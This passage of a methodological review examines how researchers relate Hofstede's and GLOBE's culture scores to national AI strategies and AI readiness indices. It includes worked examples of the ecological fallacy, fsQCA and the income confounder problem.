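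If GLOBE's respondents described their societies accurately, the negative correlation makes sense, because people have less to worry about where rules are clear and reliable. Danes and Singaporeans would be relaxed about the unknown because their societies are orderly. Hofstede instead doubts that most managers know enough about other societies to describe their own objectively, and thinks the respondents were complaining. A manager who longs for order will say that the country has too little of it, so the practices scale would measure values, with low scores indicating a strong desire for order.

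GLOBE's scores for practices and values are also negatively correlated (−0.62), which fits both explanations. Singapore is a problem for Hofstede's explanation, however, because its managers described an orderly society and outsiders see one too. Hofstede also argues that the two projects agree more than their labels suggest. When he reanalysed GLOBE's 18 sets of scores, they formed five groups that resembled his own dimensions. But *Individualism–Collectivism in Hofstede and GLOBE* (Brewer and Venaik, 2011) found major contradictions on individualism as well, including in how it relates to economic prosperity.

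The choice of scale has led researchers to opposite conclusions. According to the University of Queensland Business School, a researcher using Hofstede's scores found that the most corrupt countries were the highest in uncertainty avoidance, while another project using GLOBE's scores found the reverse. *The conceptual difference really matters* (Alipour, 2019) compared the two uncertainty avoidance scales on firms in 44 countries between 1990 and 2017. Firms took fewer risks where Hofstede's index was high, but GLOBE's practices scale showed no such effect.

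A study of AI could go wrong in the same way. If AI use had a correlation of −0.5 with Hofstede's index, its correlation with GLOBE's practices could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.99, given the correlation of −0.62 between the two scales, so even its sign would be uncertain. A researcher who thinks that anxious people avoid chatbots has a reason to use Hofstede's index, while one who thinks that strict rules discourage experiments needs GLOBE's practices. Neither should describe the result as just an effect of uncertainty avoidance.

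### From countries to individuals

Even a perfect country score could mislead someone who used it to predict how individuals behave. This mistake, called the ecological fallacy, is to assume that a relationship between group averages also holds among the people in each group, where it can be reversed.

This hypothetical example has three countries with three people each. Each person's first number is their dislike of uncertainty from 0 to 10, and the second is the hours they use AI each week.

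| Country | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 7 | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 5, 6 |
| C | 7, 10 | 8, 9 | 9, 8 | 8, 9 |

The country averages for disliking uncertainty and using AI rise together, so the correlation between countries is +1. Within each country, people who dislike uncertainty more use AI less, so the correlation is −1. Both correlations are correct, since people in country C, for instance, might dislike uncertainty most and still use AI most because their employers provide it. Surveying individuals does not solve the problem if the analysis ignores country. Pooling all nine people gives a correlation of +0.8.

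Brewer and Venaik (2012), in *On the misuse of national culture dimensions*, found that researchers and teachers were still making the mistake of applying Hofstede's and GLOBE's country scores to individuals. They argue that the dimensions do not exist at the level of individuals. Country averages on the questions behind a dimension rise and fall together, but individuals' answers to the same questions need not, so a US individualism score of 91 or 60 does not measure how individualist a particular American is.

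Inferring how countries differ from how individuals differ is just as unsafe. For example, the slight positive link between power distance and individuals' willingness to use a technology does not refute the prediction that countries with high power distance adopt less.

Country averages can still predict outcomes for whole countries. Hofstede accepted that nations are not the best units for studying culture but called them "better than nothing", since they are usually the only ones available. As Taras and colleagues point out, schools, laws and news media are also largely national, and they can both reflect shared values and pass them on. Comparing a country's average values with its national AI strategy involves no ecological fallacy, because the strategy is a decision made for the whole country. Comparing those values with the share of the population using AI also avoids the fallacy, provided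 the conclusion is about countries. If individualism scores predicted that share well, even after allowing for income and for the similarity of neighbouring countries, they could help to estimate AI use where no one has measured it, but they would not show that the individualists in each country were the ones using AI.

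## Studies of national AI strategy documents

To compare national AI strategies with culture scores, researchers first have to turn dozens of pages of prose into numbers.

### Turning a strategy into data

Researchers usually code the documents by theme. They list the topics that come up across the strategies, then record a 1 for every topic a strategy mentions and a 0 for every topic it leaves out. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, did this for 74 documents, counting revised strategies separately. They found 95 countries with a strategy but excluded those without a public text in English. Support for AI research appeared in 71 of the 74 documents and the ethical use of AI in 68, but only 23 had human rights as a goal. A 1 can represent a whole chapter or a single sentence, so these counts don't measure how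 much a topic matters to a government.

Researchers can also cluster countries, or group those whose plans have similar profiles. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, rated 34 countries' plans as high, medium or low on six aspects, such as data management and AI governance. For algorithm management, they checked whether each plan discussed ethics, bias, transparency and trust. The high profile had all four, the medium had only bias and transparency, and the low had none. They then assigned each country to the profile its plan most resembled. The United States was high on all six aspects and Canada was low on all six.

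Topic modelling software can find themes in strategy documents without researchers choosing them in advance. It identifies groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each document as a mixture of these groups. Researchers still have to decide what each group of words means. George Mason University's *Unpacking the ‘AI wardrobe’* (2025) describes how a team led by the political economist J.P. Singh used this method on plans from over seventy countries.

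### Fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis

Several of the studies that compare strategies with national characteristics use fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA), which the American sociologist Charles Ragin developed. fsQCA is used to find combinations of conditions that regularly go with an outcome, whereas a regression estimates how much the outcome changes, on average, with each factor. The method allows several different combinations to lead to the same result. The sets are "fuzzy" because a country can partly belong to one.

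Suppose a researcher wants to know whether countries that are both collectivist and task-oriented (high on Hofstede's masculinity dimension) write detailed AI plans. The example has five imaginary countries.

The first step is calibration, which converts each raw score into a degree of membership between 0 (fully outside the set) and 1 (fully inside). The researcher might decide that a country with an individualism score of 20 is fully collectivist and one with a score of 80 is not collectivist at all. If membership falls in a straight line between those scores, a country that scores 32 has a membership of (80 − 32) / 60 = 0.8. Real studies often use an S-shaped curve instead. The researcher calibrates task orientation and the number of topics in each plan in a similar way.

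A country's membership in a combination is the lower of its memberships in the parts. This gives x for the recipe and y for the outcome:

| Country | Collectivist | Task-oriented | Both (x) | Detailed plan (y) | min(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
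| Sum | | | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

Consistency measures how reliably the recipe goes with the outcome:

consistency = sum of min(x, y) / sum of x = 2.1 / 2.2 = 0.95

It would be exactly 1 if no country belonged to the recipe more than to the outcome. Only country B breaks that rule, and only slightly. Coverage measures how much of the outcome the recipe accounts for:

coverage = sum of min(x, y) / sum of y = 2.1 / 2.7 = 0.78

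Half of the missing 22% comes from country D, which has a fairly detailed plan without being collectivist.

The researcher then repeats this for every other combination of conditions and lists the results in a truth table. Membership in "not collectivist" is 1 minus membership in "collectivist", and each country goes in the row where its membership is above 0.5.

| Collectivist | Task-oriented | Countries | Consistency with a detailed plan |
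|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A, B | 0.95 |
| No | Yes | D | 0.86 |
| Yes | No | C | 0.71 |
| No | No | E | 0.64 |

Finally, the researcher sets a minimum consistency and simplifies the rows that meet it. With a minimum of 0.8, the first two rows pass. They differ only in collectivism, so collectivism drops out and the recipe is "task-oriented". With a minimum of 0.9, only the first row passes, and the recipe is "collectivist and task-oriented". The researcher's choice of minimum therefore determines whether collectivism seems to matter.

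Membership scores also depend on the thresholds chosen in calibration. Fatima, Desouza and colleagues (2021), in *What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence?*, set full membership in the set of democracies at 8 on a ten-point scale and the midpoint at 5. They saw a case for setting zero membership at either 4 or 2. If membership rose in a straight line from that threshold to 0.5 at the midpoint, a country scoring 4 would have a membership of 0 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

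Some recipes may fit a few dozen countries by chance, because there are so many possible recipes. Each condition can be present, absent or irrelevant, so four conditions allow 80 recipes and six allow 728. A recipe will also look consistent if nearly every country has the outcome. If every plan had a membership of 0.9 in "supports research", every recipe would have a consistency of at least 0.9, even if its conditions had nothing to do with research.

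### What the studies of culture found

*National AI Strategic Plans for the Public versus Private Sectors* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2024) used fsQCA to compare the plans of 34 countries with Hofstede's original four dimensions. It concluded that countries write plans consistent with their national cultures. Collectivism and task orientation mattered most, and countries high on both tended to have more detailed plans. Countries that emphasised only one sector generally chose industry over public services.

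The result fits the idea that central planning is easier where people put collective goals first. But the United States, which has the highest individualism score in Hofstede's 2015 file, had one of the most complete plans in the same researchers' cluster analysis. This does not refute the finding, because fsQCA allows a different combination of conditions to produce a detailed plan. That flexibility also makes fsQCA findings hard to refute. The choice of culture scores also affects how countries are classified. With a midpoint of 50, Portugal counts as collectivist on the old individualism scores but not on the revised ones, so using the revised scores would move it to a different row of the truth table.

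In 2025 the same three researchers published a study of 33 countries in *Government Information Quarterly*, again using fsQCA. According to the Queensland University of Technology's summary, *The hidden driver of AI success*, they found that culture was closely tied to AI readiness but only loosely to the contents of plans. They describe plans as aspirational and shaped by imitation, political cycles and global benchmarking. Half of Hofstede's dimensions mattered only in combination with others. For example, low uncertainty avoidance went with better research and development, while Italy combined high uncertainty avoidance and low indulgence with poor research performance. Italy is a single case, though, and its research may be weak for other reasons, such as low funding.

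The two papers seem to disagree about whether culture influences plans, perhaps partly because they emphasise different things. The clearest result of the 2024 paper was about how detailed the plans were, and culture could affect how thorough officials are without determining which policies they choose. A recipe can also have high consistency but low coverage, in which case plans would match culture in the countries that fit the recipe, but culture would explain little about plans in general.

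The conditions also changed, since the Italian example includes indulgence, which is not one of the four dimensions in the 2024 paper. Four conditions produce a truth table with 16 rows, but six produce 64, and with 33 countries, at least 31 of those rows are empty. fsQCA software can simplify its recipes by assuming what countries in the empty rows would have done, so adding dimensions can change the recipes even if the plans stay the same.

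The later conclusion about plans is safer because it also fits the same researchers' earlier work. In Brookings' *WEIRD AI*, they sorted 34 countries by whether they were Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They expected similar countries to have similar plans, but the plans were less similar than they expected. Among the 15 countries with all five characteristics, for instance, Australia, Britain and the United States had strong provisions for managing data, while Canada, Germany and Sweden did not.

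The close tie between culture and readiness needs more scrutiny, because individualist countries tend to be rich and readiness costs money. fsQCA does not account for income unless the researcher includes it as a condition. Readiness and detailed planning may even be linked to individualism in opposite ways, since Komatsu and colleagues found that readiness rises with individualism, while the 2024 paper linked detailed plans to collectivism. One possible reason is that poorer countries, which are often more collectivist, write ambitious plans to try to catch up.

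*WEIRD AI* also concluded that Eastern countries were concentrating on research capacity and Western ones on safeguards. That contrast partly disappears in the researchers' next article, the cluster analysis of the same 34 countries. *WEIRD AI* lists China and Japan among the countries with weak data management plans and Russia among those with weak AI governance plans, but the cluster analysis rates each of them high in the same area. These countries' cultures can't have changed between the two articles, so the differences must come from how the researchers measured or grouped the plans.

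Cannavale, Claudio and Koroleva (2025), in *Digitalisation and artificial intelligence development. A cross-country analysis*, used GLOBE's scores for 38 countries and ran regressions instead of fsQCA. They also interviewed experts from China, Italy, Russia and the United States, which GLOBE places in different cultural groups. They identified risk aversion as the pivotal factor, and included in it uncertainty avoidance, future orientation, institutional collectivism (how far a society's institutions encourage collective action), power distance and performance orientation.

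This is a very broad definition of risk aversion. The scores are also GLOBE's practices scores, so an apparent effect of uncertainty avoidance could come from living in a well-organised society rather than from fearing the unknown. The regressions explain a ranking of countries' digital competitiveness, not the text of their strategies. The evidence on strategies comes from the interviews, in which experts described how cultural values influence national plans, regulation and the involvement of interested groups. Experts may know how officials reached a decision, but they may also rely on familiar ideas about national character. China and the United States differ in so many other ways that interviews in four countries can't isolate the effect of culture.

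### Signalling

Governments may write AI strategies for reasons that have little to do with their people's values, such as signalling to investors, researchers and rival governments. The economist Michael Spence developed signalling theory in 1973 to explain how job applicants convince employers of abilities that employers can't observe. A qualification works as a signal because weaker applicants find it harder to get.

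Fatima and colleagues applied the theory to 34 national AI plans, treating governments as the senders and citizens, other countries, research centres and bodies such as the OECD as the receivers. They compared the plans' contents with five national conditions: democracy, effective government, openness to reform, political participation and support for technology. No correlation between a condition and a topic, positive or negative, was larger than 0.31, which is below the roughly 0.34 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level with 34 countries. Because the correlations were weak, the researchers used fsQCA to look for combinations of conditions, but the weak correlations could also mean that these conditions have little to do with what a plan contains.

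Democracies with a weak technological base, such as New Zealand, Uruguay and Lithuania, stressed algorithmic ethics most. The leading version of this recipe had a consistency of 0.88 but a coverage of only 0.32, so it left about two-thirds of the emphasis unexplained. The researchers suggest that these countries want protection from AI that outsiders might use on them, and that ethics is easier to build in before an industry exists. Both explanations concern a country's position in the market, although democracy itself may partly depend on shared values.

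The study also rated whether the signals were true. It classed statements about research and data as deliberate and accurate, and promises to use AI in public services as unreliable. However, it based these ratings on a comparison of the plans with national conditions and did not check whether governments later introduced the services.

Faveri and Bhasin found the goal of becoming an AI leader in 59 of 74 strategies. Signalling would explain why so many countries state this goal. Most of them cannot lead the world, but stating the goal may attract companies and skilled workers. By Spence's logic, the statement is a weak signal because any government can write it, while a budget is more convincing because it costs money.

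### Copying and income

According to George Mason University, the topic models grouped countries into Ibero-American, EU and East Asian clusters, and a cluster of Commonwealth and English-speaking countries. Singh's team suggests that states learn from one another, often along old colonial and linguistic ties. Spain, for example, organised its plan around broad objectives called *ejes*, which some Latin American governments adopted in theirs. In *AI's shadow global governance*, Singh notes that Spain belongs to both the Latin American and EU clusters, which fits the idea that plans spread through networks.

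Countries that share a language and colonial history also tend to share values, so we can't tell from the clusters alone whether Latin American governments copied Spain or reached similar conclusions because their cultures are similar. The *ejes* are better evidence of copying, because a shared value would not by itself lead officials in different countries to use the same headings. If ten governments use the same model, their plans are closer to one observation than to ten, and treating them as independent will overstate the certainty of a study's results.

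Africa is another likely case of copying. Faveri and Bhasin found that African countries' strategies matched the African Union's continental strategy more closely than European or Nordic-Baltic strategies matched their regional ones. They suggest that governments with few AI specialists used the continental document as a template. But the African Union adopted its strategy only in 2024, so earlier national plans can't have been modelled on it, and the Union may have borrowed from them. Faveri and Bhasin also argue that strategies worldwide have been converging since 2020, although they did not test the causes. Their yearly counts are weak evidence of a trend because the number of strategies they coded ranged from 3 for 2017 to 18 for 2019.

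Income should affect what governments promise, because some policies are expensive. Singh's team found that leading AI countries emphasised basic science, while developing countries might encourage technology hubs. Radu's *Charting the AI Landscape* (2026) compared strategies from 25 countries at different income levels and found that a pro-innovation approach dominated. To carry it out, some countries offered extensive subsidies, tax credits or government purchasing, while others barely mentioned these policies. This roughly fits the idea that governments copied one another's goals but had to choose policies they could afford, though Radu's study did not test that explanation.

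Income and geography do not fully explain countries' AI strategies. *How countries write their AI futures* (Antoine and Chalmers, LSE Business Review, 2026) scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Countries could receive similar scores even if they used different words. The scores formed four clusters.

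| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, with climate and data | United States, Britain, Belgium, Denmark, Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, with ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Balanced, with economic and public-sector themes | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Peru |
| Little emphasis on any theme | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

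Antoine and Chalmers use these results to argue against dividing the world into American, European and Chinese models of AI policy. The clusters also have no obvious relation to uncertainty avoidance. France and South Korea, which score 86 and 85 on Hofstede's index, are in the cluster that emphasises ethics and regulation, as the theory predicts. But Malaysia, which scores 36, is in the same cluster, and Belgium, which scores 94, is in the growth-oriented one. Japan and Singapore share a cluster despite scores of 92 and 8.

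These clusters look very different from the regional ones Singh's team found, perhaps because the two methods detect different things. Topic models depend on which words occur together, so they pick up borrowed phrases well. Antoine and Chalmers tried to compare priorities regardless of wording. Both results could be right if governments borrow language from their neighbours but give it different weight.

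### Changes from one document to the next

A country's position can also depend on which document a researcher chooses. Antoine and Chalmers placed the United States in the growth-oriented cluster based on its 2025 Action Plan, but they say that its shorter, more targeted legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put it elsewhere. This difference shows that a single text is a poor measure of a country's lasting values. It is not evidence that American priorities changed in a year, because the two documents had different purposes.

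Other governments have revised their strategies as the technology and politics changed. When Radu wrote *The second generation of national AI strategies*, eight countries had already published updated versions. Faveri and Bhasin report that newer plans give more weight to computing power, national control of data and safety. Hofstede's scores can't explain such changes, because each country's score is fixed in the dataset and its actual values probably change much more slowly than its AI policy. Culture could still help explain why countries differ at any one time, but if a study compares one country's 2018 plan with another's 2024 plan, differences due to the date may look like effects of culture.

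### What a strategy can reveal about values and conduct

*Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) is based on an analysis of 22 European strategies, observation of three committees drafting AI strategies over six months, and three interviews. The drafters deliberately linked AI to cultural identity and everyday life, and combined fear of falling behind with hope to make action seem urgent. A strategy's appeals to national values therefore show what officials thought would persuade their readers, and are at best indirect evidence of what the public believes. The study did not measure whether readers were persuaded.

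It can be unclear whether a document states government policy. The passage on inequality that *WEIRD AI* quotes from France's plan comes from a 2018 report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani. When President Emmanuel Macron presented the French strategy that year, he committed to far less than Villani had proposed, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. A researcher who codes Villani's report as French policy will therefore record commitments that the government did not make.

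Strategies also leave out much of what governments do with AI. Faveri and Bhasin found national security goals in only 15 of their 74 documents, and suggest that governments may cover security in separate strategies. According to Denford and colleagues, the US Department of Defense accounted for about 85% of federal AI spending in 2022, so someone who read only civilian strategies could greatly underestimate the military's role.

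Few strategies make it easy to check whether the government kept its promises. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) found that only nine of the countries it examined used indicators in their strategies or planned to define them. One of the most common indicators, which appeared in five countries, was demand for AI skills in job advertisements. An increase would be hard to interpret, because employers might ask for more AI skills even if the strategy had no effect.

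## Regressions of AI readiness on culture scores

Researchers who use readiness indices do not need to code documents, because the indices already give each government a score. Komatsu and colleagues compared readiness scores with Hofstede's dimensions in 61 countries. They took readiness from the 2024 edition of Oxford Insights' index, which combines 40 indicators into a score from 0 to 100, and culture from Hofstede's 2015 file. They excluded any country that lacked one of the six culture scores. Readiness in the 61 countries ranged from 29 to 87.

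### From six correlations to one equation

The researchers first correlated readiness with each dimension separately. Then they ran a multiple regression, which estimates how readiness changes with one dimension when the other five stay the same. The p-values in this table give the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no relationship. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

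| Dimension | Correlation with readiness | p | Coefficient in the joint model | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.55 | <0.001 | 0.224 | 0.001 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.47 | <0.001 | 0.271 | <0.001 |
| Power distance | −0.38 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.972 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.31 | 0.015 | −0.099 | 0.061 |
| Masculinity | −0.10 | 0.459 | −0.078 | 0.184 |
| Indulgence | −0.01 | 0.924 | 0.099 | 0.121 |

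Masculinity and indulgence were not significant in either analysis, although Komatsu and colleagues had expected all six dimensions to matter. Individualism had the strongest correlation with readiness and on its own accounts for 30% of the variation (0.55 squared). In the joint model, a ten-point increase in individualism is associated with 2.2 more points of readiness, and a ten-point increase in long-term orientation with 2.7 more.

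Power distance has no separate effect in the joint model. Individualist countries tend to have low power distance, so its simple correlation with AI readiness reflected differences that individualism accounts for just as well. This fits Minkov's finding that the two look like one dimension. The paper still suggests that hierarchy may slow the spread of AI, despite its own regression result.

The result for uncertainty avoidance is less clear. Its coefficient has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to just above zero. Japan scores 84 points higher than Singapore on this dimension, so the implied difference in readiness could be anywhere from roughly zero to 17 points. The simple correlation is also weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.015 suggests, because the researchers tested six dimensions and one could seem significant by chance. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold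 by the number of tests, which gives 0.008. The correlation for power distance would still be significant at that threshold, but the one for uncertainty avoidance would not.

Together, the six dimensions account for 54.6% of the variation in readiness (R² = 0.546). Six columns of random numbers would account for about 10% on average in a sample of this size, and adjusting for the number of predictors lowers the figure to 49.6%. That is still a lot, but it could arise without any influence from culture if the culture scores are correlated with something else that affects readiness, such as wealth.

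### Three countries in the equation

The published coefficients make it possible to calculate what the model predicts for any country with Hofstede scores:

readiness = 46.81 + 0.003 × power distance + 0.224 × individualism − 0.078 × masculinity − 0.099 × uncertainty avoidance + 0.271 × long-term orientation + 0.099 × indulgence

Komatsu and colleagues discuss the United States, Singapore and Japan as examples of countries with high readiness. Putting their scores into the equation gives these contributions, in points of readiness:

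| | United States | Singapore | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 46.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Power distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Individualism | 20.4 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Masculinity | −4.8 | −3.7 | −7.4 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −4.6 | −0.8 | −9.1 |
| Long-term orientation | 7.0 | 19.5 | 23.8 |
| Indulgence | 6.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| **Predicted readiness** | **72** | **71** | **69** |
| **Actual readiness** | **87** | **84** | **76** |

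The three profiles are very different, but the predictions are almost the same. The United States gets most of its points from individualism, while Singapore and Japan get theirs from long-term orientation. The model adds the contributions, so a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another.

Komatsu and colleagues conclude that high readiness does not require any particular culture, and they explain each country separately. American individualism encourages start-ups, Singapore's acceptance of authority lets the government lead, and Japan's caution goes with careful planning. These explanations are plausible but hard to test. Hierarchy is supposed to hold countries back in general but help Singapore, so neither a high nor a low readiness score in a hierarchical country would count against the theory.

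All three predictions are too low, partly because the researchers chose the countries for their high readiness, and countries chosen that way usually score above the prediction. The average readiness in the sample was about 65. The United States was 22 points above that, but its culture scores predict a lead of only 7 points. In each of the three countries, all of which are rich, culture scores account for about a third of the lead over the average country.

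### Adding income

Komatsu and colleagues did not control for income. They call their results associations, warn that the 61 countries may not be representative, and recommend that future studies add GDP, digital infrastructure and education. Among those 61 countries, individualist and long-term-oriented ones tended to have higher readiness scores in 2024. This description holds up reasonably well, since no country was an extreme outlier and the cultural dimensions did not overlap enough to make the regression unreliable. It is unclear how much of the pattern would remain among countries with similar incomes.

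A partial correlation gives a rough answer. It is the correlation left between two things after removing whatever a third can predict about each of them. Let a be the correlation between individualism and readiness, b the correlation between income and individualism, and c the correlation between income and readiness. Then:

partial correlation = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²))

The study gives a as 0.55. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.6 and c is 0.8. The top of the fraction is then 0.55 − 0.48 = 0.07, the bottom is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48, and the partial correlation is about 0.15. With 61 countries, it would have to be about 0.25 to be significant, so a strong correlation would have shrunk to one that could easily be due to chance.

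Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, regressed Oxford Insights' readiness scores on income per head and on whether a country was in Latin America or the Caribbean. Together they accounted for 39% of the variation, so c, the correlation between income and readiness, can't be above 0.63 in his data, well below the illustrative 0.8. However, the notes to one chart give the number of countries in the Oxford index as 364, far more than exist, so the data may contain repeated or mismatched entries, and mismatches would usually make a correlation look weaker.

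*Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025) points to a higher value. It found a correlation of 0.89 between the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index and economic complexity in 125 economies. Economic complexity measures how diverse and sophisticated a country's exports and research are. It differs from income, but richer economies tend to be more complex.

Komatsu and colleagues do not report b, the correlation between income and individualism in their sample. This table shows how much of the 0.55 would remain for several possible values of b.

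| Income and individualism (b) | c = 0.63 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

Individualism's correlation with readiness would fall by at least a third in every case. Whether it stayed significant depends on numbers that no one has published for these 61 countries, though anyone could calculate them from the public data on culture scores, readiness scores and national incomes.

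Controlling for income might weaken the correlation with readiness less for long-term orientation than for individualism. If long-term orientation had a correlation of only 0.3 with income, its correlation with readiness would fall from 0.47 to 0.40, even if income and readiness had a correlation of 0.8. Long-term orientation also had the larger standardised effect in the joint model, 0.52 compared with 0.44 for individualism.

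*Socioeconomic and Cultural Determinants of the Development of Artificial Intelligence* is closer to the study needed. It covered 60 countries between 2012 and 2022 and considered economic conditions as well as Hofstede's scores. It found that GDP per head had a highly significant effect on AI development, so leaving income out of the regression is risky.

Controlling for income treats it as a confounder, but income could also be a step on the way from culture to readiness. Gorodnichenko and Roland argue that individualism makes countries richer. If they are right, and richer countries then spend more on data centres and universities, some of the effect of individualism runs through income, and controlling for income removes it. The simple correlation may then be closer to culture's total effect, and the partial correlation to the effect it has by other routes. The partial correlation is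 the one to use for testing whether culture explains anything beyond income, but a low value would not prove that culture has no effect on readiness.

### What a readiness score measures

The Oxford index covers infrastructure, data, the technology sector and government, including whether the government has a national AI strategy. According to the 2023 *Government AI Readiness Index*, a strong technology sector needs a good business environment, research spending and skilled workers. All of these would help a country with almost any modern technology.

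Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues (2026), in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, tested whether different indices measure the same thing. They compared the 2023 Oxford index with four other measures in about 149 countries: the IMF's index, the United Nations' index of online government services, broadband subscriptions per head, and a composite of AI investment, publications, talent and policy from Stanford University's AI Index.

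Countries that did well on one measure usually did well on the others. The researchers summarised the agreement with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when several measures rise and fall together. If k is the number of measures and r is their average correlation, then:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The five measures had an alpha of 0.93, which implies an average correlation of about 0.73 between them. The first component of a principal component analysis is the combination of the measures that captures the most variation between countries. Here it captured about 76% of that variation.

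Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues call this shared factor national AI capacity. But two of the five measures, online government and broadband, are not specific to AI, and the Oxford index correlated slightly more strongly with the online government index (0.89) than with the IMF's AI index (0.86). The factor could just as well be called digital development or capable administration. The researchers acknowledge that the indices share some components, such as infrastructure and education, which makes high correlations unsurprising.

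Komatsu and colleagues explain the result for individualism with arguments about experimenting and accepting new ideas, which would apply to AI in particular. But if a readiness score mostly reflects good broadband, good schools and competent officials, a correlation with individualism may have existed long before anyone was preparing for AI. A researcher could check this by replacing the readiness index with the online government index. If the culture coefficients stayed about the same, the study would have found little specific to AI.

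Levy Yeyati found much less agreement between indices than Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues did. Five leading indices had an average correlation of 0.47, and adding two newer ones lowered it to 0.33. The Oxford and IMF indices were closely correlated (0.93), but an index of AI capacity from the British news company Tortoise Media had almost no correlation with the OECD's index of digital development (0.05).

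The two papers' results differ mostly because they use different indices. The Oxford and IMF indices cover most of the world, from very poor to very rich countries, and emphasise government and infrastructure. Several of the other indices cover only around 40 countries, many of them rich, and correlations are usually weaker within a narrow group. Some also give higher scores to countries with larger AI industries. China came 2nd on Tortoise's index and 23rd on Oxford's, while Estonia came 32nd and 21st. Komatsu and colleagues' results may therefore apply to administrative readiness and not to technical strength.

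Levy Yeyati also argues that countries with more documents in English tend to look readier than they are. English-speaking countries such as the United States and Australia have some of the highest individualism scores in Hofstede's data, so this bias could create part of the correlation between individualism and readiness. He adds that governments "invest for the index" by publishing strategies they have little money to carry out. Some of the readiness score would then come from the same announcements that researchers code when they study national AI strategies.

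Repeating the study with newer data won't be a straightforward check. Oxford Insights changed the index's central question in the *Government AI Readiness Index* (2025), so a different result could reflect the new definition rather than a change in the countries.

### Institutions and other rivals to culture

Good institutions are another possible explanation for high readiness. *A Synergistic Model of Technological Capacity, Institutions, and Culture*, an article in *Emerging Science Journal*, compared institutions with culture as predictors of 102 countries' progress toward "Society 5.0", the Japanese government's term for a society that uses digital technology to improve people's lives. Institutional quality was the most robust predictor. The link between digital capacity and good outcomes was also stronger in countries with better institutions, so technology seemed to help more there.

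Among the cultural dimensions, power distance had the clearest effect, which was negative. Individualism and long-term orientation had weaker effects. In Komatsu and colleagues' joint model, by contrast, power distance had no effect and the other two were the only significant predictors.

The studies explain different outcomes, so they do not contradict each other. In the Society 5.0 study, the outcome was human well-being and development, and AI readiness was one of the possible causes. Hierarchy could reduce how much people benefit from technology without making their government any less prepared. Because readiness was not the outcome, the study also does not show that institutions explain readiness better than culture does.

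That comparison would be difficult to make fairly. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.65 between readiness and political stability, which is higher than the 0.55 for individualism, although the samples differ. But readiness indices already include the quality of government, so a regression of readiness on institutions partly predicts an index from its own components. Culture scores don't have this advantage. Gorodnichenko and Roland also found that culture and institutions affect each other, so a regression that includes both may attribute some of culture's influence to institutions, or the reverse.

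Mandon searched more broadly for the best predictors of the IMF's index, among 67 historical, political and economic characteristics that researchers had used to explain economic growth. Because no one knows which of them belong in the equation, he used Bayesian model averaging. This method estimates a great many regressions with different combinations of predictors and gives more weight to the regressions that fit well without being too complicated. A predictor is robust if it keeps appearing in the regressions with the most weight.

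Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 all predicted higher preparedness, while a history of coups and revolutions predicted lower preparedness. Confucian heritage and being in East Asia also predicted higher preparedness. This is some of the better evidence that culture matters, because Confucian heritage was tested alongside economic history. The finding also fits the result for long-term orientation, which began as a measure of Chinese values. But Mandon lists only five AI leaders with Confucian influences: China, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. They have much else in common, including decades of rapid industrial growth.

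Mandon also identified ten rich economies that were better prepared than their economic complexity predicted: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Hong Kong, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore and South Korea. On Hofstede's scales, Denmark and South Korea are far apart in individualism, uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation. The United States was not among the ten because it was about as prepared as its economic complexity predicted, so its individualism may not be needed to explain its preparedness, except perhaps as a reason why its economy became so complex.

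### Countries that are related to one another

The p-values in all these regressions are calculated as if each country were an independent observation. But neighbouring countries copy each other, and countries with common ancestors inherit similar languages, laws and values. The Pacific nations of Tonga and Tuvalu, for example, are more than 1,500 kilometres apart but share customs from the same Polynesian ancestors. Neither copied AI strategies nor inherited similarities are separate observations.

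If 60 countries were really 20 groups of three identical copies, a correlation would need to be about 0.44 to be significant, rather than about 0.25 for 60 independent countries. Komatsu and colleagues' correlations for individualism (0.55) and long-term orientation (0.47) would still be significant, but those for power distance and uncertainty avoidance would not. With 12 groups of five, the threshold would be about 0.58, and none of the four would be significant. Real countries are not identical copies, so the true thresholds are lower than in these examples, but probably higher than those for independent countries.

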